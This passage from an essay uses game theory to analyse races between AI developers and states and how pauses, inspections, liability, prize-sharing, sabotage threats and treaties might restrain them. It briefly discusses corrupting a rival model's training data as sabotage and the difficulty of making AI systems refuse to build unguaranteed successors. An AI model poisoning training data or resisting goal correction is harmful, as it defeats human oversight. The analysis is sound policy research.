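Barrett then lets the threshold lie anywhere between 590 and 610. Preventing the catastrophe is still worthwhile for the group once the loss from it reaches about 55, but he calculates that coordination now requires a loss of 8,703. That figure looks like a mistake. Under his payoff formula, a country that does slightly less than its share saves about 29.5 per unit and raises the risk by 5 percentage points per unit, so it has reason to do its full share once the loss reaches 590. Wider uncertainty does raise the required loss steeply, to 3,150 by the same formula if the threshold lies between 550 and 650.

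A little uncertainty about the threshold therefore does only a little harm. In a separate working paper, Barrett and Dannenberg describe a dividing line between small uncertainty, where they expect collective action to succeed, and large uncertainty, where they expect it to fail. In the example with speeds, the dividing line is a range of possible limits 50 units wide. If the limit were somewhere between 10 and 20, nobody would add an extra unit, because it would add 10 points of risk, an expected loss of 5.

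Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect. Countries that care only about the average loss treat an equal chance of losing 10 or 20 as a loss of 15. Groups of participants in the laboratory experiments in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) behaved largely as the theory predicts.

AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all. Governments could set a limit, for instance on the computing power used to train a model, but slightly exceeding it would only add a little risk, whereas crossing the threshold in the theory causes a catastrophe. Some person or institution therefore has to penalize developers that exceed the limit.

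But a large enough loss can outweigh the uncertainty. In the example with a range of 100 units, racing stops being dominant once each developer would lose more than 100 in a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, including their own family, may well put their loss above 100. A company's shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if managers count only that loss, it may fall below 100. The same uncertainty could therefore leave a company in a prisoner's dilemma even though the people who run it would personally prefer to stop.

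Better measurement could help by narrowing the range of where the threshold might lie. Barrett mentions research on signals that a natural system is nearing a tipping point, but he warns that they can miss real thresholds, flag false ones, and come so late that stopping is very expensive. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities have similar weaknesses, and rivals would also have to believe each other's results.

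### Could the developers govern themselves?

Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, uses a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal to support her finding that users can police their own commons. Farmer-governed systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food than government-run ones, even though many of the government systems had more modern engineering.

Ostrom's fieldwork led her to eight principles that lasting institutions for managing a commons tend to share (listed in *From Firms to Computation*, 2025). Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, argues that they also apply, with some changes, to the shared risks of new technologies. The closest AI has to such an institution is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. According to Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except xAI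 belongs to it, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

| Ostrom's principle | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and how much there is | The leading companies are easy to name, but nobody can measure how much risk is left |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Difficult, since the same limit costs a leader and a follower different amounts |
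| Users help to change the rules | Companies can do so through the forum, but most people who bear the risk are not members |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Weak, because rivals cannot see each other's unreleased models |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | A company can avoid a voluntary body's penalties by leaving |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No body has authority over all developers |
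| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Uncertain, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals |
| Small institutions within larger ones | Companies answer to national governments, but no authority stands above those |

Ostrom also lists conditions that make users likely to organise in the first place. It helps if they depend on the resource for their living, care about its future, trust each other and have organised before. They also need cheap and reliable indicators of its condition, and a shared understanding of how their actions affect it. AI developers have some experience of working together, and their researchers often know each other. But they disagree about how dangerous their technology is and have no agreed indicator that could resolve the disagreement.

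Users of a shared resource usually organise only after they have seen real scarcity. Herdsmen can wait for bare patches in the grass, but developers who waited for equally clear evidence of danger might get it too late. Rules and inspections also benefit everyone, including those who don't help provide them, so each developer would like the others to do the work. Ostrom treats these problems as further dilemmas that users must solve before they can solve the original one.

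Ostrom and colleagues argue that a region with many self-governing groups is safer because the groups try different rules, and one group's error seldom destroys all the region's resources. Ostrom's evidence comes largely from places where people could recover from mistakes, whereas a single error with AI could harm everyone.

Ostrom and colleagues describe four kinds of users of a shared resource. Some never cooperate, some cooperate only if they are sure that others won't exploit them, some cooperate first and hope others will respond, and a few are altruists. Cooperation can grow if the first kind is rare enough. The AI industry may similarly include some developers that would race even if everyone else paused, and others that race only because the first group does. More trust would help the second group only if something also restrained the first.

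### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement to pause can benefit its members even if some developers don't join. In the first five-developer example, each racer adds 1 percentage point of risk, and each developer loses 50 in a catastrophe. A developer that pauses gives up 1, and each member's pause, including its own, reduces its expected loss by 0.5. Two members therefore break even, and three gain. If three pause and two race, each member gets −1 and each outsider gets 0. All five are better off than if everyone raced, when each would get −1.5, but the outsiders gain more than the members.

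That makes the pact hard to enlarge. A fourth developer would get −0.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. Each of the three members has reason to stay only because the other two could not gain by continuing without it, so a member that left would expect the pact to collapse. In Barrett's climate model, a self-enforcing treaty also has three members when fear of crossing a threshold isn't enough to keep countries cooperating, and it cuts emissions only slightly.

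Treaty members have more leverage over outsiders when they know the threshold for catastrophe. Barrett considers a game in which six players hold €40 each and face a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left unless they contribute €120 between them. If all six sign a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five can contribute just €84, so the outsider has to pay the missing €36 and ends up with €4. AI developers could do the same only by taking all the risk that is safe to take, leaving none for the outsider. Since nobody knows how much risk is safe, they would be endangering themselves.

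How much harm an outsider does depends on how dangerous it is by itself. If each racer adds 1 point of risk, a sixth developer that always races lowers each of the five members' payoffs by 0.5, and pausing still leaves each member 1.5 better off than racing. If the outsider moved faster because it won the customers and researchers the members gave up, the pause would stop being worthwhile once the outsider added 4 points by itself. But if the first racer creates all the danger, as in the stag hunt, one outsider is enough to make the pause pointless.

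A fast follower is a company that reaches the leaders' capabilities later, often more cheaply because the leaders have shown what works. If the follower is nine months behind, the leaders can pause for about nine months before it catches up. They may have longer if the follower depends on copying them, because a pause leaves it with less to copy. Fast followers therefore limit how long a pause can last, but a short pause can still be useful.

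Open-weight developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters, of their trained models, so anyone can run and modify them. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a company that kept it on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. Ostrom's first principle then cannot be met, because anyone with enough computing power could use the technology.

Newcomers also change how existing users behave. Ostrom and colleagues note that when people arrive who don't share a community's rules, its members feel threatened and may stop restraining themselves or join the race to use up the resource. This can happen before the newcomers have done much damage.

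Yet quick copying also makes winning less valuable. *Why AGI is not like climate change* cites the spread of open weights as one reason to doubt that a winner would stay ahead. In the first five-developer example, suppose that copying cuts a leader's gain from racing from 1 to 0.4. Racing still exposes it to 0.5 in expected damage, so it would now rather pause, regardless of what the others do. A follower, however, gets much of the benefit without making the discoveries itself. Copying can therefore remove a leader's reason to race and strengthen a follower's. Leaders may then be ready to pause while the followers, whom they most need to persuade, are not.

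## Solutions proposed by game theorists

In the example with L = 20, each player gets 5 if both pause (R) and 1.25 if both race (P). If only one races, it gets 7 (T) and the other gets −2 (S). Racing therefore gains a player 2 if the other pauses and 3.25 if the other races. A solution that removes the first gain makes a mutual pause stable. One that removes both makes pausing dominant, so neither player has to trust the other. The proposed solutions change the players' beliefs, their payoffs, or who the players are.

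*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. These factors match the five changes that Jervis thought would help states cooperate.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will hold back (q) | Open laboratories |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Joint safety research |
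| Low exposure | Higher S | A share of the prize for the loser |
| Low advantage | Lower T | A fine for racing alone |
| Shared downside | Lower P | A fine for everyone who races |

With the payoffs above, trust does not help until something else has brought T below R. Lowering P alone is risky because it leaves the gain of 2 from cheating unchanged, and the game becomes chicken once P falls below −2.

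Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Negotiators who can't tell which game they are in would be safer preparing for the prisoner's dilemma, although inspections and fines cost more than reassurance.

### Changing beliefs

Some rivals may race because they are wrong about the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) tries to correct this mistake, starting from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R), 2 for a mutual race (P) and 0 for holding back while the other races (S). It lowers P to 1 because a mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters think. It also lowers T to 3 because a lone racer may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, since spies could steal its model and rivals could copy it by studying its answers. Haste also makes the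 racer more likely to lose control of its model.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer dominant, but racing is still weakly dominant. The payoff for racing while the rival pauses (T) now equals the payoff when both pause (R), so a racer loses nothing if its rival pauses and still gains 1 if its rival races. A player with any doubt that its rival will pause therefore does better to race. T has to fall below R before trust can help. The paper offers its numbers only as a crude summary, and they leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than defeat. Including that would lower T further, perhaps below R.

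Talking is the easiest way to build trust, but it works only if the players have no reason to lie. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who plans to chase the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by promising to wait for the stag. An AI developer that plans to race, however, benefits from persuading its rival to pause. At L = 45, where the game is a stag hunt, it gets 4.5 if its rival pauses and −2.5 if its rival races. It would promise to pause whatever it intended, so its rival learns very little from the promise.

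Actions such as letting outsiders watch training runs are better evidence than talk that a developer intends to cooperate, because a developer that planned to race would give up a lot by imitating them. Askell and colleagues expect companies to be willing to make such sacrifices, because a developer that visibly trusts its rival more tends to give the rival reason to do the same. Distrust spreads in the same way. Talk is still useful for settling what counts as a breach, since two companies that both want to keep an agreement can disagree about how much safety testing it required.

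Rivals can also start small, as Jervis suggested. Suppose the two players divide their contest into ten stages, each with a tenth of the payoffs. A player that pauses in the first stage while the other races ends up only 0.325 worse off than if it had raced too, and it can race in the next stage. A player that cheats by racing while the other pauses gains 0.2 once, then loses 0.375 in every later stage in which both race. Cheating therefore leaves a player worse off while both expect more stages, though cooperation can still fail if they know which stage is the last.

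*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the American and Chinese governments would ideally stop, but each fears that the other will carry on, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs. They can set a loose limit at first and tighten it later. Small steps protect the players only if the gains from winning the race also come in small steps. If one stage gives its winner a decisive lead, almost all the temptation to cheat is in that stage.

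### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment takes effect only when enough others have made it too. Suppose two players can each sign a pledge to pause that binds them only if both sign. A player that signs alone keeps racing and gets 1.25, the same as if it hadn't signed. If both sign, each gets 5. Signing can therefore raise a player's payoff by 3.75 and cannot lower it.

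The pledge solves the prisoner's dilemma as long as it is binding. If it is only a statement of intent, each player still gains 2 by breaking it after both have signed. In a stag hunt, a statement of intent may be enough.

With more players, the incentive to sign depends heavily on how many signatures the pledge requires. In the first five-developer example, if the pledge takes effect with three signatures, every developer would prefer to stay out while three others sign. If it requires all five, each developer has a strong reason to sign, because one refusal returns everyone to −1.5, while five signatures give everyone 0.

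If the agreement requires every developer to join, a single developer that would race regardless can block it. A developer may also refuse as a tactic. The other four would then get −0.5 each by going ahead without it, which is better than letting the pledge lapse, and the holdout would get 0.5, more than it would get as a member. A rule against partial agreements and renegotiation would remove this temptation, but the four would gain by changing the rule once a developer refused. A penalty for staying out is more reliable, and treaties have used one.

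### Catching a breach in time

Verification changes both beliefs and payoffs. Suppose that when one player breaks a mutual pause, the other has a probability d of detecting it in time to race too. If it does, both get P, which is 1.25. The expected payoff from breaking the pause is then 7(1 − d) + 1.25d, which is less than the 5 from a mutual pause if d is above 2/5.75, or about 35%. A mutual pause can therefore be stable even if inspectors miss most breaches.

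At 35%, though, a player would have to be almost certain that its rival intended to comply. Better detection reduces the need for trust because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating and protects the other player, which gets 1.25 instead of −2 whenever it discovers the cheating in time.

| Chance of catching a breach in time | Lone racer gets | Player that pauses against it gets | Confidence needed to pause |
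|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −2 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40% | 4.7 | −0.7 | 87% |
| 50% | 4.1 | −0.4 | 65% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 20% |

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes that an audit catches 80% of breaches and that auditors choose which developers to examine at random. If they reached only half of the developers in time, the overall chance of detection would be 40%, and the confidence needed would rise from 20% to 87%. An agreement like this one would therefore benefit greatly from auditing every developer.

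False alarms weaken verification too. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach 20% of the time, and each false report set off a race, a mutual pause would be worth only 4.25, and the chance of catching a real breach would have to be at least 48%. An agreement can limit this damage by giving the accused time to answer before anyone retaliates, but a guilty party would use that time to get further ahead.

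Tan worries that good information could make matters worse at the end of the race, because a player that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out its own unsafe system rather than accept defeat. He therefore wants verification to come with some guarantee for the loser. This danger is real if rivals only monitor each other, but it is smaller if they have also agreed to stop well short of AGI, because they would still have time to react if an inspector found a breach.

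Such a limit must be based on something inspectors can measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power. They gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and only those centres receive new chips. States also restrict research that would let developers train models as capable as the prohibited ones with less computing power or with scattered chips. These research restrictions may be the hardest to check, because algorithms, unlike chips, have no physical form that inspectors can look for.

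### Making racing more expensive

A charge on racing changes the payoffs directly. If the charge is above 2, racing alone is worth less than the 5 each player gets from a mutual pause, so a mutual pause is stable. If it is above 3.25, pausing is the better choice whatever the other player does. Between 2 and 3.25, the game is a stag hunt, and the confidence a player needs that the other will pause falls from 60% at a charge of 2.5 to 20% at a charge of 3.

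A reward for pausing would have the same effect on the players' choices as a charge of the same size. But someone would have to pay the reward every time a player paused, whereas a charge that deters players only costs money to administer.

Within one country, the government can impose the charge through taxes, fines or licences. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't abandon safety testing. They think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive. They also note that the self-regulation scheme run by American nuclear plant operators has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and punish offenders.

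Regulators would have trouble measuring how dangerous an AI system is, and a company could move to a country with laxer rules. A government can limit such moves by applying its rules to everything sold in its market, wherever it was built. But it cannot charge a foreign government for racing. If only one of two rivals faces the charge, that rival pauses and the other's payoff rises from 1.25 to 7. National rules can therefore solve the game among a country's own companies while making its government more worried about companies abroad.

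A developer pays liability only if something goes wrong, so the expected cost is the payment multiplied by the probability of having to make it. A lone racer in the example has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected cost would exceed a charge of 2 only if liability were above 20, twice the value of the whole prize. To make pausing dominant, liability would have to be above about 22 if both racers had to pay in full after a catastrophe, or 43 if only the one responsible paid and each was equally likely to be responsible.

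A company worth 10 can't pay damages of 20. If it goes bankrupt after losing 10, the threat of liability deters it only as much as a charge of 1 would, which is too little. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Tan proposes collecting the money in advance, through catastrophe bonds or an account held by an independent custodian. A developer that deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate would lose this deposit even if no harm followed.

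He calculates that a player who deploys should be liable for 2D, where D is what each of the two players loses in a catastrophe, because the deploying player should take both losses into account. If D is 100, the liability is 200. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help, particularly against disasters that people survive.

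The deposit Tan describes could be much smaller than his formula requires. The formula assumes that the developer pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 15% of the time in the earlier example, where π = 85%. But under his proposal, a developer without a certificate always forfeits the deposit. A deposit of 30 would therefore deter it as much as a liability of 200. Even 30 might not stop a developer that expected to dominate the world, so Tan also wants to make winning less valuable.

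### Sharing the prize

Suppose a player that races alone and wins must give a share x of the prize to the player that paused. The racer has a 90% chance of winning the prize of 10, so it gives up 9x on average. Its payoff becomes T = 7 − 9x, and the paused player's becomes S = −2 + 9x. When x is above 2/9 (22%), T is below the 5 that each player gets from a mutual pause, so a mutual pause is stable. When x is above 3.25/9 (36%), S is also above the 1.25 that each player gets when both race, so pausing is dominant.

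The protection a player gets depends on who receives the money. If a lone winner had to give it to a charity that its rival cared nothing about, a share above 22% would still make a mutual pause stable. But S, the payoff for pausing while the other player races, would stay at −2 however large the share, so a player that paused alone would have no protection.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so well before any of them is close to earning such sums. A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would donate about $488 billion.

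That is just under 10% of its profit. At these rates, a company would give away 22% of its profit overall only if it earned more than 11% of world output, so the original clause would do little to slow the race in the example. O'Keefe and colleagues had other aims, mainly reducing unemployment and inequality and preserving political stability.

They answer the objection that governments should simply tax such profits by saying that a tax might well be better, but that a clause needs only the consent of companies and its money can be spent across borders. Their answer to the worry that companies would evade the clause is weaker. They say careful contracts can close loopholes, but doubt that the clause alone could stop a company that deliberately broke its promise.

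Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it makes companies more careful because they mind losing less. In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.4, enmity is 0.8 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Suppose each company considers profits going to the agreed causes 40% as bad as a catastrophe. If both pledge 62.5% of their profits, effective enmity falls to 0.4 and the leader can take full precautions without falling behind. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to 0.45. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize because full precautions remove the risk of catastrophe.

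Their clause takes effect only when all competitors have signed, so no company handicaps itself by signing early. They also find that companies seldom want to leave after learning each other's capabilities, because leaving would bring back the dangerous race. This is good evidence that the clause could last until the end of the race, but not that it would last longer. A company that has won safely no longer needs the clause and might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

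In Tan's model, the loser would need an even larger share. With D = 100, an investment of 1 and a safety probability of 85%, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize to stop the leader from deploying too early. When the shares are equal, there is no extra reward for being first, so fear of catastrophe can restrain both players again.

States care less about money than about what a victorious rival might do to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI would not help it trample on other countries. Such a guarantee would raise S by making defeat less frightening. But AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each system would also have to refuse to help build one without the guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make even one system behave that reliably. If someone did succeed, nobody could change the AI's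 goals, which would be dangerous if those goals turned out to be mistaken or malicious.

### Fewer players

If the two players in the example merged, the new player would get the whole 10 from pausing, but an expected 5 from racing (a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 40). It would therefore pause, and there would be no other player left to cheat. But a merger between companies has to be allowed under competition law, and it can make a race closer if the wrong companies combine. Rival states can't merge, though they could build AI together.

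Young sketches a consortium of this kind. Members would register their plans before each large training run and share their model weights. Full membership might require a fifth of the leading laboratories' computing power and 80% of the best score on standard tests. Newcomers could start at a lower level. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours.

The incentive to stay grows with the number of members, since each gets access to everything the others contribute. Young sketches a proof that this incentive can sustain cooperation if audits are affordable and punishments credible. But the proof uses a theorem for players who observe each other perfectly, and the audits in the model miss a fifth of the breaches.

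Sharing AI models also makes the members more evenly matched, and one-shot game models predict the most dangerous races between evenly matched competitors. A member that leaves keeps whatever it has already copied, so losing access would be a weaker punishment as the technology came closer to completion. A consortium that trained its most capable systems only in shared facilities would be harder to break away from, but governments would have to give up much more control to create one.

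A competitor can also promise to drop out of the race. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, cite this promise as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a trailing team would make the race safer by withdrawing and helping the leader. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, with an enmity of 0.8. If the middle team withdraws, the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.5 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. If its help also raises the leader's capability to 1.3, the leader can take full precautions.

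A team that promises to help the leader must decide whether the leader is close enough to advanced AI and careful enough, and it has every reason to think it would be more careful itself. An outside judge and a definite trigger would make the promise more believable. Even then, the promise might encourage some teams to hurry, because the first to come close would gain a helper as well as the lead.

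### Threatening sabotage

The threat of an attack could lower T without anyone's agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It was written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals will try to stop it.

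The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because data centres are exposed and moving them underground would take several extra years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes two ways such a regime could develop. States might carry out these attacks, or fear of them might be enough to make each state hold back.

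Suppose successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth less than 5 if sabotage has more than about a 29% chance of success. The threat of sabotage works even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the racer believes its rival would attack.

Suppose also that sabotage is certain to work and would give the saboteur the 5 it expected from a mutual pause, but that it might start a war costing the saboteur a further 100. Since the saboteur could get 1.25 by joining the race instead, it would choose sabotage only if the chance of war was below about 4%. The threat is therefore more believable when the available methods are mild, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they won't need missiles.

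*Against racing to AGI* doubts that the methods will stay mild. If AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, states may have only missiles left to use. One of them might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there. The threat also deters only a government that already understands how others see its project. And it might not work for long, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres.

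To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They compare the agreement on fortification to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defences to keep deterrence working. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades and would use the time to introduce inspections.

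Inspections would also have answered one of their own objections to a moratorium. They dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. But a state planning sabotage also has to know about its rival's projects to target the right one. Spies can gather this information without permission, but sabotage based on a mistake could start a war, whereas a mistaken inspection report would first lead to a dispute.

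### Treaties and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each country could have left the work to others, so the treaty took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

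The first five-developer example shows why the two rules should be used together. Suppose the five developers are countries, and each gains 0.3 from trade with each of the others. Members refuse to trade with outsiders. As before, a country that gives up racing has a net loss of 0.5.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.6 |
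| Three | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Four | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The trade ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A country does best to join if at least three others have joined, and to stay out if fewer have. If the treaty takes effect only with four members, no country loses from the ban while the group is too small. The last country then has no reason to hold out, because staying outside would give it a payoff of −0.7, compared with 0.5 if there were no trade ban.

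The ozone case was easier than AI in other ways. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, but no substitute offers a government the power it hopes to gain from AI. Several rich countries had also restricted some uses of CFCs before the treaty existed, and poorer countries received extra time, and later money, to make the change. These advantages make it difficult to tell how much of the treaty's success came from the trade rules.

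Access to chips could give countries some of the incentive to cooperate that trade in chemicals did. Under the regime in *The Closing Window*, a country that refused monitoring would receive no new AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that if the United States and China led an agreement, they could draw in nearly all other countries. Their combined influence would serve much the same purpose as requiring a minimum number of members. But refusing to sell chips can't deter a country that makes its own, and a country that expected to win the race outright might not care about losing trade.

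In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would keep such a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. For this to work in the example, a country would have to lose more than 2 in goodwill by breaking its promise. Finke notes that reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

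Countries may be more willing to join an agreement if they can leave it. A withdrawal clause also gives the other members warning if one decides to race, so they can race too and get P instead of S. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. He would let a country withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider catching up.

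The treaty also needs a way to end. None of the agreements Finke examined, including the Montreal Protocol, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. He suggests a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out what would make further development safe. If developers expected the limits to end on a known date, they could spend the time before it preparing to race. The organisation would therefore have to convince them that the limits would stay until its conditions were met.

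## Experiments with people

Promises, inspections and fines will restrain developers only if people respond to them roughly as game theory predicts. Experimenters test such predictions by paying volunteers to play the games. The results can show how people behave in each game, but not which game AI developers are in, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

### A race for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a game for pairs of strangers. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy" (the instructions did not mention AI). In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a company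 forward 1 step, and Unsafe development moved it 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

Each round paid small sums in a currency worth 2p a unit.

| Payoffs in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

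The player who had gone further by the end also won 100 units (£2), or 50 in a tie. But a winner could have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

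A single round is a deadlock, with P = 2 and R = 1. The prize and the setback can change the game over a whole race. Suppose that each player must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The payoffs for a race of average length are then:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | Even certainty is not enough |
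| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

These figures suggest that people should be much more careful at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han also predicted a difference, in a plan they registered before collecting data, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They had also predicted that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how often that person chose Unsafe, but this prediction failed too.

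The table may mislead because real players can choose Unsafe in only a few rounds. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 from choosing Safe throughout. In the 60% version, the figure is 103. A small breach is therefore tempting, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the maximum risk makes little difference to how tempting it is.

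The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions. But the researchers recruited them months later and from a different mix of countries, which makes the comparison less reliable. South Africans made up 69% of this group but 23% of the group with the 60% maximum. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for personal characteristics and partners' influence on each other.

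After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high right after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

Even the link to the rival's last move is somewhat fragile. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect is much smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance. Reckless pairs may have become reckless by provoking each other early on, but in that case the last move matters less than the pair's earlier moves.

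The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. In the simplest analysis, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who are behind do take more risks, as expected, when both players have just chosen Safe, but this pattern is statistically significant in only one of the two analyses that test for it. Earlier choices also affect who falls behind, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect. Putting some players behind from the start would be a cleaner test. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, vary starting positions this way, but their players decide how much to invest in research rather than how safely to do it.

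Also, a reckless winner in this race could ruin only itself, and a careful loser kept its few units whatever happened to the winner. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to the fear of losing a race. It did not test how they would respond to a catastrophe that could hit both sides.

Few other experiments with people have an AI theme. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in races of this kind and found that they behaved more extremely than people. In an informal experiment described in the blog post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, and this scenario may have raised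 their estimates. That is mildly encouraging, but groups of about twenty are too small to settle much, and someone who expects cooperation may still not cooperate.

### When the least careful player decides

If the first racer creates all the danger, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game with this structure but no catastrophe. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each person's earnings depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

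Nobody in this game can gain by letting the others down, so it is a pure stag hunt with many hunters. Even so, the groups' lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there. The payoffs help explain why. Choosing 7 instead of 1 earns a player 60 cents more if everyone else also chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. If those are the only possibilities, players should choose 7 only if they are more than 50% sure of the whole group. In a group of fifteen, that means being about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen, and few people would be that sure after one disappointing round.

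Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) list competition in research and the adoption of new technology among real situations that can have a similar structure. Other experimenters think such failures are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The outcome depends heavily on the details of the game, especially whether the players can talk to each other.

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested how communication affects play in two-player games, some of them like the stag hunt. When both players could announce their intentions beforehand, they settled on the better outcome, although the announcements weren't binding. When only one player could, they did not reliably reach it. One side's statement apparently isn't enough, even if it is sincere, because the speaker still doesn't know what the listener will do.

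### Paying to prevent a disaster

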